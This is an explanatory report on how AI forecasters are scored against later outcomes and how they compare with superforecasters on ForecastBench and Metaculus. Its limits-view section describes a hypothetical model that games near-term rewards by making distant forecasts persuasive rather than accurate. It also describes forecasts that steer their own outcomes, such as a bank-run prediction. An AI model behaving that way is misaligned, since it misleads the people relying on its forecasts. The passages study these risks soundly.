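# Scoring AI Predictions Against Later-Revealed Outcomes

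## How a forecast is scored once the outcome is known

A forecasting question asks how likely a future event is, and the answer is known once the event happens or its deadline passes. Psychologists have put such questions to political experts since at least the 1980s. Researchers now also put them to artificial intelligence, mostly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The forecaster states a probability, which the organisers record with its date and later score against the outcome. Even the people who set the questions don't know the answers beforehand, so they can in principle use this method to grade an AI system whose judgement is better than their own.

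### One question, start to finish

Resolution is the decision, under criteria fixed in advance, of what the answer to a forecasting question turned out to be. On September 28, 2025, for example, ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, published a question on whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the long-course world record in the 400m individual medley on October 28, according to Wikipedia. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reproduces the wording. The question's resolution criteria are the event, the type of pool, the date and the source used to decide the answer.

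Suppose a model that knows the current record holder answers 90%. The organisers store the number and its date. The horizon is the thirty days from forecast to resolution. On October 28, they check the data. If McIntosh still holds the record, the question resolves Yes and the outcome counts as 1. Otherwise, it resolves No and the outcome counts as 0.

Forecasting questions are often hard to word precisely. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use the clairvoyance test in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what its words mean. The researchers concede that some of their wording fell short, for instance on what makes a country a formally declared nuclear power, and they rescored the forecasts under other readings to see how much the results changed.

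People and programs also misapply clear criteria. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites repeated mistaken or disputed resolutions on the betting site Polymarket, and an error rate of 1–5% when a search-based program resolved questions. Errors of that size hurt confident forecasters' scores most. If 2% of recorded answers are wrong, a forecaster who is rightly 99.9% sure gets the best expected score by reporting about 98%.

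### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The usual score for yes/no questions is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is (f − o)² averaged over questions, where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower is better. The 90% forecast on McIntosh scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if she keeps the record and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if she loses it. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is the baseline for an uninformed forecaster. Some older work adds the squared errors for Yes and for No, which doubles every score. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) does this, so its scale runs from 0 to 2 and an uninformed judge gets 0.5 on a yes/no question.

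The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is never above zero, and higher is better. Metaculus, a forecasting site, bases all its scores on this one, and its *Scores FAQ* warns about extreme forecasts in particular.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event happens | Log, event does not |
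|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves either score very little if the event happens. If it doesn't happen, the Brier score barely changes, but the logarithmic score drops by another 2.3. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens gets a logarithmic score of negative infinity. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

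Forecasters often revise their answers while a question is open, and a late answer is easier than an early one. In a four-year tournament sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, organisers computed a Brier score for each day a question was open, averaged those scores within each question, and then averaged across questions. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain that a single average over all days would have let long-running questions outweigh short ones. Metaculus also averages over time, and if a question resolves early, it counts the remaining days with a score of zero. For example, the question of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 can only resolve early as Yes. If Metaculus counted only the days up to resolution, forecasters could game the score by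 forecasting nearly 100% at the start and lowering the figure later, whatever they believed.

### Why an honest report gives the best expected score

A poorly chosen score can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the score were the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened, with higher scores being better. Metaculus gives the example of a fair die. The true chance of rolling a six is about 17%, yet a forecaster who says 5% scores 0.80 on average, while one who says 17% scores 0.72. Scoring by the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome has the same fault.

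A proper scoring rule is one whose expected value is best when forecasters report the probability they believe. The Brier score qualifies, and the proof is short. Let q be the forecaster's belief and p the report. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it does not and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

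The last term, q(1 − q), does not depend on the reported probability p. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so forecasters get their lowest expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening has an expected score of 0.21 if they report 70%, 0.25 if they report 90%, and 0.30 if they report 100%.

Seemingly harmless changes can break this property. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed a Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, expressed as a percentage. They wrote that the index was still strictly proper because it preserves every ranking. A reader objected that on a single question the index simply measures the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is not a proper score. The Forecasting Research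 Institute, which runs ForecastBench, conceded the error, though the rankings were indeed unaffected.

The proof holds only if the probability q does not depend on the reported forecast p. This condition may fail when a widely read forecast of a bank run helps to cause one. The proof also applies to the average score, not the chance of coming first. Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 contest who admitted to shaping the answers to maximise the chance of winning. When many questions depend on one evenly matched election, a forecaster who treats the result as certain will come first half the time, despite reporting the wrong probabilities.

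### Calibration, and telling cases apart

An average Brier score mixes several things. Allan Murphy, also writing about weather forecasts, showed in 1973 how to separate them. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, and compare each group with how often its events happened. Then

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination.

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, the share of all events that happened. It is a property of the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency within each group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall base rate, and it grows as the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Statisticians usually call discrimination "resolution", but Merkle and Hartman's term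 avoids confusion with the resolution of a question.

Here is an invented example with twenty questions, six of which resolve Yes. Five of those six fall among the first ten questions.

| Forecaster | First ten (five happen) | Other ten (one happens) | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 30% | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 50% | 10% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
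| Cy | 80% | 0% | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Ana gives the base rate every time. She is perfectly calibrated, since 30% of the events she called 30% happened, but her forecasts are no help to anyone who needs to know which ones to prepare for. Ben is calibrated as well and can tell the two groups apart. Cy sorts the questions exactly as well as Ben does, yet overconfidence leaves Cy behind Ana. (Under the logarithmic score Cy would be ruined, having given 0% to an event that happened.)

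Judging by calibration alone can favour the less useful forecaster. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and one question about each, asking whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to the rest. One of the five front-runners wins, a rate of 20% rather than the forecast 10%, so this forecaster looks less well calibrated. The better-informed forecaster still gets the better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better.

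The split needs care on mixed questions because each group must have enough forecasts to estimate a frequency, and the result depends on which answer counts as Yes. Asking whether McIntosh will lose the record instead of keeping it changes no forecaster's Brier score, but it changes the set's base rate and therefore the reported calibration and discrimination. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score splits in a similar way. Two forecasters can also reach similar totals for different reasons. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), language models trained on different proper scores improved by similar amounts, but more of the Brier-trained model's gain came from using relevant information.

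### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Average scores of 0.10 and 0.15 are very little evidence of which system is better if the two systems answered different questions. A forecaster who knows only the correct base rate b expects a score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin-flip questions and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues consider a set of fifty questions of each kind. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events but no skill on the coin flips averages about 0.125. A forecaster with modest skill on the coin flips and none on the rare events gets a better average, about 0.10.

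Forecasters who choose their own questions have an incentive to pick easy ones if they are scored by a raw average. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90% to protect that average, even if they know the probability exactly. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, found that across three sets of forty questions, differences between questions explained 61–87% of the variation in Brier scores, while differences between models explained 0.8–7.5%. The second range is uncertain because they tested only seven models, but the gap between the two ranges is large. Some of the variation between questions is luck, since an outcome that surprises everyone worsens everyone's score.

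The simplest remedy is to compare each forecaster with a crude rule applied to the same questions. Another ForecastBench question asked whether riots in the Philippines over a 30-day period would exceed their average for the previous year. A no-change rule assumes the latest count will repeat, a base-rate rule uses how often past periods exceeded such an average, and a trend rule continues the recent rise or fall. *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021) recommends including simple and established methods in every contest, such as a random walk (effectively a no-change rule) for a stock index. These rules can be hard to beat. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, specialists had trouble outdoing base-rate extrapolation on leader turnover, policy changes and economic indicators.

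Head-to-head scoring compares forecasters only on questions they share. The Metaculus Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100, so the scores on any question sum to zero. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) instead subtracts the question's mean Brier score from each forecaster's and divides by the standard deviation of the scores on that question. Both methods handle differences in question difficulty well, but the result depends on who else answered, so an ordinary forecaster looks good in a weak field.

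Adjusting scores for question difficulty is meant to allow comparisons between forecasters who share no questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty from the Brier score, then adds back the average difficulty. If the average is 0.15, a score of 0.25 on a question of difficulty 0.30 becomes 0.10, while a score of 0.08 on a question of difficulty 0.05 becomes 0.18, which reverses their ranking. The difficulty estimate comes either from how a whole field of forecasters did on the question or, where a betting market exists, from the Brier score of the market price.

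*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute in which rankings by the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score. The method assumes that a harder question raises everyone's score by the same amount. On ForecastBench's market questions, however, Dominus found that a one-point rise in the market's error was associated with a rise of only about two-thirds of a point in the average forecaster's error. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment objects that such comparisons are extrapolated rather than head-to-head. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells the services of human forecasters, but ForecastBench's own team lists the same limitation.

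The humans in these comparisons are usually superforecasters, people selected for an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. The term comes from the IARPA tournament, which began in 2011 and posed 100 to 150 questions a year. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes how one competing team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of forecasters, scored them by Brier score, and each year promoted the top 1% to a group of "super-forecasters". Promotion did not depend on credentials, but luck surely played some part, and the paper describes the group's later forecasts as likely, but not guaranteed, to be good.

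### Grading a forecaster who knows more than the examiner

An examiner who marks an answer by reading it can reward only what they recognise as right. Suppose a panel of specialists all put the chance of a coup this year at 60%, and an AI system puts it at 5%. The specialists would fail the system if they marked it by their own judgement, and specialists who struggle to beat a base rate are poor judges of a forecast. Scoring the forecast against the outcome doesn't require anyone to follow the system's reasoning or agree with it. If the year ends without a coup, the system's squared error is 0.0025 and the panel's is 0.36.

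Ratings of a forecaster's reasoning still have to be checked against outcomes. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used a language model to rate forecasters' written explanations against 60 patterns of good and bad judgment, then compared the combined rating with the forecasts' accuracy to test whether it was meaningful.

One coup that fails to happen proves little, since events with a 60% chance fail to happen four times in ten. Detecting small differences in skill takes a long record. If one forecaster correctly says 70% on every question and another says 60%, the first scores better by 0.01 per question on average, but on any single question scores either 0.07 better or 0.13 worse. The expected gain reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions, and later if the outcomes tend to go the same way.

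## Three views of what a good forecasting record shows

Even when a record is long enough to rule out luck, people who study AI forecasting differ on how far to trust the forecaster on new questions. They give three main answers, which this report calls the general-skill, narrow-skill and limits views. On the general-skill view, a strong record is among the best evidence of good judgment, and so a reason to trust the forecaster on new questions. On the narrow-skill view, the record mostly shows an ability to answer short, clearly defined questions with plenty of relevant data. On the limits view, the skill may be real but fail on the questions people most want answered, because the answers are years away or because the forecast changes what happens.

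### The general-skill view

Most tests of AI have fixed answers, which a model may have seen in training. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *ForecastBench* from future events instead, because no model can memorise an outcome that hasn't happened yet. They also note that the date on which a model's training data ends is only an estimate, that later rounds of training can add newer facts, and that developers have a financial incentive to exaggerate their scores. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, concludes that forecasting scores can improve only through better reasoning and a better understanding of the world.

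The grade also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. The economist Tim Harford points out that experts and language models can both produce plausible justifications for their answers. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), he recommends asking an AI system something nobody knows yet, because the outcome gives new evidence about the justification. Only final scores are independent of opinion, however. ForecastBench's original design graded questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites against the latest crowd forecast until the questions resolved.

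The scale also extends past human performance, since a Brier score can keep falling towards zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* treats the superforecasters' score as a reference point that AI systems may pass. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* calls such a benchmark "impossible to saturate", though FutureSearch sells AI forecasts.

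It is less clear how much better forecasts can get. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people on geopolitical events, because they think most of the remaining error is due to chance. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves similarly expects AI to end up only slightly better than the best people. He and his co-authors studied American football, baseball and film takings, and found prediction markets barely more accurate than very simple statistical models.

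The blogger Scott Alexander disagrees, with about 70% confidence. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* he replies that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep results uncertain, which makes them a poor guide to wars and elections. Still, the gains he expects are modest. He roughly estimates that if a market of very good forecasters gave a 50% chance to an event that later happened, the best possible AI would have given it between 54% and 62% on average. The general-skill view doesn't depend on his being right, because if people are already close to the limit, a system that matches them still gives about the best forecasts anyone can get.

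Using a record on past questions to predict performance on new ones requires the further assumption that forecasting draws on abilities useful elsewhere. Bastani and colleagues list data gathering, causal reasoning and probabilistic thinking among these abilities, and consider forecasting a valuable proxy for general intelligence. Metaculus presents the scores from FutureEval, its programme for testing AI forecasters, as a measure of how far to trust an AI that calls a risk small enough to ignore.

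Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, trusts these systems on the kinds of questions they have been tested on, such as who will win the next election. He would even accept AI opinions on divisive subjects from systems with a strong record, so that a voter could ask what the country might look like under each presidential candidate. But he says there is less data on long-term, society-wide or truly weird events. His own movement is funding work toward a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, and two AI forecasters put the chances of such a treaty at 1% and 2.2%. He admitted that staying hopeful was "a bad look", but reasoned that the question was probably outside what such systems are good at.

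In November 2026, Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* listed three areas where AI forecasting skill is unproven. One is conditional forecasts, such as the likelihood of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions.

Causal forecasts are even harder to check. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue under them, so a correct conditional forecast would not show whether electing them harms the economy. Nobody can rerun an election with a different winner, so the institute is testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

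The last area is AI progress, which top human and AI forecasters have underestimated year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year, but it then solved one.

### The narrow-skill view

Good Judgment makes the fullest case for this view, though it sells human forecasts and would lose business if clients decided AI was just as good. It starts from the principle that a test can only show skill at the kinds of questions it contains.

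Half of ForecastBench's overall score comes from dataset questions, which a program generates from published time series such as stock prices and interest rates. Good Judgment argues that AI has built-in advantages on these questions because the history is long and the base rates are clear. Most of the questions that have resolved so far had short horizons, although the benchmark's horizons run up to ten years. Developers also know the templates and data sources, so they can train a system on the same kinds of series, even though they can't memorise next month's figures.

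Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that many market questions, which ought to be a better test of judgment, are really dataset questions. It cites one on whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system may also have copied the market's price. Good Judgment's clients tend to ask about new geopolitical situations with little data, and they often want a range of outcomes with reasons. Someone also has to frame the question. When Good Judgment had AI systems try this, the systems assumed data that didn't exist and wrote ambiguous resolution criteria.

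Some people who don't sell forecasts share these doubts. Paleka and colleagues warn that a good benchmark score may not mean good forecasting, because the questions may be unrepresentative and developers may tune their systems to the test. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many who expected an early win also thought it would mean little. One respondent noted that if enough AI systems entered, one would eventually win by chance.

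Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, give evidence that forecasting performance depends on a question's subject and wording. They tested four language models on 150 questions, with and without news articles. One question asked whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. A model that answered correctly without the news changed its answer when given articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials.

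Their results don't fit Good Judgment's account neatly, however. Without news, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.14 on geopolitics and 0.26 on finance, the subject with more data. That doesn't prove it was better at geopolitics, because the finance questions may have been harder, and there were only 25 questions on each subject. The models are also well out of date, but a subject with plenty of data is clearly not always easy for AI.

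The forecaster Robert de Neufville has moved away from the narrow-skill view. In 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks hard-to-quantify judgment matters less than he had believed. People often rely on such judgment because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. His example is a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single tournament question. The system belongs to Preseen, an AI forecasting company he works with, so he too has an interest in the answer.

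### The limits view

Someone can accept every score on the leaderboard and still doubt that the skill will extend to distant questions. In *Recursive forecasting*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Arun bases this doubt on how developers train models. They usually reward a model soon after it answers, so outcomes can decide the reward only for questions that resolve quickly. Answers about the distant future have to be graded on how good they look at the time. A model that pursues only near-term rewards would therefore learn to be accurate on questions that resolve quickly and persuasive on distant ones. In Arun's imagined case, outcomes decide the reward only for forecasts that resolve within about a month, and the model's three-month forecasts are already more polished than accurate. Its one-month record is genuine, but it doesn't show how the model forecasts when the outcome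 will come too late to affect its reward.

Arun's argument is about a possible future model and depends on the model having that motive. A simpler version of the worry also applies to people. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warned that excellent human forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

Alexander's own trial illustrates the problem. He asked two AI forecasters for the chance that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. They said 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three may be making the same mistake, and nobody will be able to score their forecasts for more than a decade.

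The other half of the limits view concerns forecasts that people act on. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that change their own outcomes, which researchers call performative predictions. In its example, a newspaper's AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank, and readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. A published forecast of 10% makes the true chance 10%, and one of 90% makes it 90%. Both forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that each equals the true probability once people have read it. An AI that always chose the higher figure in such cases would be perfectly calibrated, but it would make bank runs nine times as likely as if it chose the lower one.

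The scores can't show this, because they compare the forecast only with what happened, not with what would have happened if the newspaper had published something else. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the report with the best expected score is generally not self-consistent, so a forecaster may have to misreport to score well. The problem could grow as a forecaster succeeds, because a forecaster with no reputation has little effect on depositors, while a strong record would make them listen. A record built while few people were listening may therefore be weak evidence of what happens once many are.

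### Where the views agree

These views conflict less than they appear to in public argument. Arun starts with an imaginary model whose one-month forecasts are noticeably better than those of the best superforecasters. Good Judgment expects language models to keep improving on short-term questions with plenty of data, and uses AI in its own work. Alexander holds the general-skill view for familiar questions and something close to the narrow-skill view for strange ones. All of them could trust an AI system's forecast of next month's interest rate decision while doubting its forecasts for 2050.

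The general-skill and narrow-skill views conflict over unfamiliar questions that resolve in under a year, such as whether a government that came to power last week will survive the year. If the skill is general, a system with a strong record should also beat good human forecasters on these questions, but if it is narrow, the system should lose most of its advantage. The limits view is compatible with either result, since the outcome is known within the year and forecasts rarely bring down governments.

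### The disputed points

The disagreement comes down to six questions, most of which evidence could at least partly settle.

- Is the comparison with the best human forecasters sound? The Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity in July 2026, using human forecasts from 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found professional forecasters ahead of the best bots, the AI systems entered in Metaculus tournaments, but by too little to rule out chance. If AI holds its own on fresh questions against people who work in teams and update their forecasts, that favours the general-skill view. A clear human lead where data is sparse would favour the narrow-skill view.
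- Do the scores reflect independent skill? If AI systems stay as accurate without access to market prices, the general-skill view gains. If their accuracy drops sharply, much of the record belongs to the people who set those prices.
- Can tests on past events replace the wait for answers? Backtesting means asking a model about events that are already over while hiding everything published since. If it works, researchers could build large records quickly, including at horizons of several years, and put the general-skill and limits views to the test. If later information leaks through, a high score may reflect memory, and the limits view stays hard to check.
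- How much do forecasts change events in practice? Large effects would favour the limits view, and negligible ones would remove half of its case. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that existing evaluations have not yet established such effects.
- Does success over weeks or months carry over to years or decades? Everyone's accuracy should fall as the horizon lengthens, so a fall alone favours nobody. If the best short-range forecasters are still the best at long range, and still beat a base rate, that supports the general-skill view. If they lose their lead, the limits view looks stronger.
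- Can anyone grade a long-range forecast fairly before it resolves? A reliable interim score, one that doesn't wait for the outcome, would let developers reward good long-range forecasts and so weaken the limits view. If the score rests on human opinion, though, it gives up the independence from human graders that made forecasting attractive as a test in the first place.

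## How AI forecasters compare with the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus run the main comparisons between AI systems and elite human forecasters. The Institute's ForecastBench ranks AI systems against forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. Metaculus holds a regular contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, and also lets bots enter its open tournament, the Metaculus Cup. By the end of summer 2026, the best AI systems were roughly level with the superforecasters on ForecastBench and with the professionals in the Metaculus contest, and one of them had won the Cup.

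### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks, the organisers publish 500 yes/no questions. Half are dataset questions, which use figures from Yahoo Finance, Wikipedia, the economic databases FRED and DBnomics, and ACLED, which records political violence and protests. The other half are market questions, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people are already forecasting or betting on the answers.

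Horizons in a single round can range from days to years. In one round from September 2025, a dataset question asked whether a measure of expected inflation from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland would be higher a year later. A market question asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by September 30, two days after the round's date. Another asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

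Bastani and colleagues keep two leaderboards. On the baseline leaderboard, models get a standard prompt and no search tools or market prices, so a rise in scores should reflect better models rather than better tools or information. On the tournament leaderboard, teams can use any method, including web search, extra training and several models at once, and they receive market prices. For dataset questions, every model sees a recent value of the series, usually about ten days old. The organisers add a system to the main leaderboard only 50 days after its first forecasts, so the newest models are missing from the ranking.

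The human forecasts come from a panel of superforecasters, who answered in July 2024, and a panel of educated members of the public. The leaderboard uses each panel's median forecast.

Newer AI systems have answered none of the questions that the superforecasters answered, so the organisers rank everyone by the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. Dataset questions have no market price to show how hard they were, so the organisers estimate their difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model. The model treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and another for the question, and estimates all these numbers together.

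This method links forecasters who share no questions through others who answered some of the same questions as each of them. Suppose the superforecasters beat an old model by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and a new model beats the same old model by 0.02 on the 2025 questions. The method then estimates that the superforecasters are 0.01 better than the new model. This is correct only if the old model was as good in 2025 as in 2024. If it had no web access, it may have got worse because its knowledge was a year older, and the new model would then look better than it is.

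The organisers also publish scores on the Brier Index, where a Brier score of 0.25 becomes 50% and a perfect score becomes 100%. Dominus found that the published index isn't comparable across dates. The superforecasters' adjusted score had been −0.0173 since July 2024, which is negative because they did better than the estimated difficulty of their questions. But their index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the figure used to convert adjusted scores back to the ordinary scale had risen by 36.9%. Readers can compare forecasters on the same day's leaderboard, but they can't tell from the index alone whether a forecaster has got better or worse over time.

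### ForecastBench results from 2024 to July 2026

In 2024, the superforecasters ranked first on the leaderboard and the public's median forecast ranked second, ahead of every language model. By October 2025, the public's median forecast had fallen to 22nd. The superforecasters still led with a score of 0.081 (lower is better), and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101.

On a scale where the uninformed score of 0.25 is 0% and a perfect score of 0 is 100%, the superforecasters reached 68% and GPT-4.5 reached 60%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 had a raw score of 0.131. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 took nearly two years and was larger than the remaining gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December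 2025 to January 2028. They thought their results probably understated AI's ability, since the models had basic prompts and no access to news. However, GPT-4.5 did well on market questions largely by copying the prices in its prompt.

The institute then invited outside teams to compete. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the gap had shrunk to 0.017 and two outside entries were tied for second place. One came from xAI, which gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model search tools and a programming environment, then averaged eight of its forecasts. The other came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company whose system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and filters the results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability. The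 two entries used different underlying models, so their tie doesn't show whether Cassi's extra steps help.

AI systems reached overall parity with the superforecasters earlier than the projected date of November 2026. They matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. On market questions, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI system had done before.

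The institute also keeps a preliminary leaderboard based only on dataset questions. In July, 17 entries on it ranked above the superforecasters, up from one shortly before. The top three entries came from a company called Torchcast. A system can join this leaderboard about ten days after its first forecasts, so its early rank depends on questions with very short horizons.

### What the p-value of 0.41 shows

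The superforecasters' median still topped the July table that de Neufville reproduces, with Cassi's system close behind. To test whether luck could explain the gap, the institute used a bootstrap, which draws many new sets of questions at random from those already answered, allowing repeats, and measures how much the gap varies between sets. The one-sided p-value for Cassi was 0.41. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would still finish at least this far ahead about 41% of the time, so their lead is very weak evidence that they are better.

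The figure doesn't mean there is a 41% chance that the two are equally good. It also doesn't prove that they are, because a test with too few questions can give a high p-value even when there is a real difference. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. The institute also calls these systems indistinguishable from the superforecasters, but a gap as large as Google DeepMind's would arise by luck only about one time in seven if the two were equally good. A test with more questions might show that some of these systems are slightly worse.

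The institute could better show parity by deciding in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, say 0.01 Brier points, and then checking whether the whole 95% interval for the gap falls within that margin.

The bootstrap also accounts only for luck in which questions came up. If the difficulty adjustment favours newer systems by 0.01, it will favour them by about the same amount in every resampled set, and the error won't show up in the p-value. Dominus counted 527 forecasters on the benchmark, and with that many entries the top scores probably owe something to luck. This is a reason for caution about Cassi's lead on market questions in particular. The institute itself thinks the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

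### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus avoids the difficulty adjustment by giving humans and bots the same questions at the same time. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest that ran from January 7 to April 15, 2026. The contest had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by March 15. All the answers were due by the end of May.

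Ten Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus pays because of their strong records, answered 99 of these questions, chosen largely at random. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. Bots had only the last 90 minutes of that period and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. However, the bots could use any news that broke on the final day, which a Pro who had answered early might have missed.

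Metaculus ranked the bots using only questions that the Pros didn't answer, and put the top ten on the bot team. Lucky forecasts on those questions therefore couldn't raise the team's score against the Pros. ForecastBench uses the same questions to rank systems and to measure how well the top one did, so luck can inflate the top system's score. To get each team's forecast, Metaculus took the median of the members' forecasts on yes/no questions and averaged their probability distributions on numerical questions.

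The head-to-head score for a question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pro team gave to what happened. If the Pros give an event a 70% chance and the bots give it 60%, the bots score −15.4 if it happens and +28.8 if it doesn't. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative average means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
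|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

The summer interval is estimated from Wilson's reported p-value of 0.935. That p-value means that if the teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 in either direction would appear in more than nine seasons out of ten.

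On yes/no questions, a score of −20 means that the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome was typically about 82% as high as the Pros'. At −0.26, it was 99.7% as high. The bots clearly improved between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, since the two intervals don't overlap, but the change from spring to summer could easily be noise (p = 0.784). Combining the two 2026 seasons gives an average of about −1, with an interval from roughly −4 to 2. That rules out a Pro lead anywhere near as large as the old one, but either side could still be slightly better.

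Both the models and the procedures around them seem to have improved AI forecasts. Metaculus runs dozens of simple bots that share a short prompt but use different models. In eight pairs of these bots that differed in how much the model reasoned, the one that reasoned more scored higher every time. Other people's bots have also pulled ahead of the simple ones. The best simple bot came second out of 96 in Q2 2025, but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots.

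Although the teams tied, the individual rankings look better for the humans. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, Wilson reports, the Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

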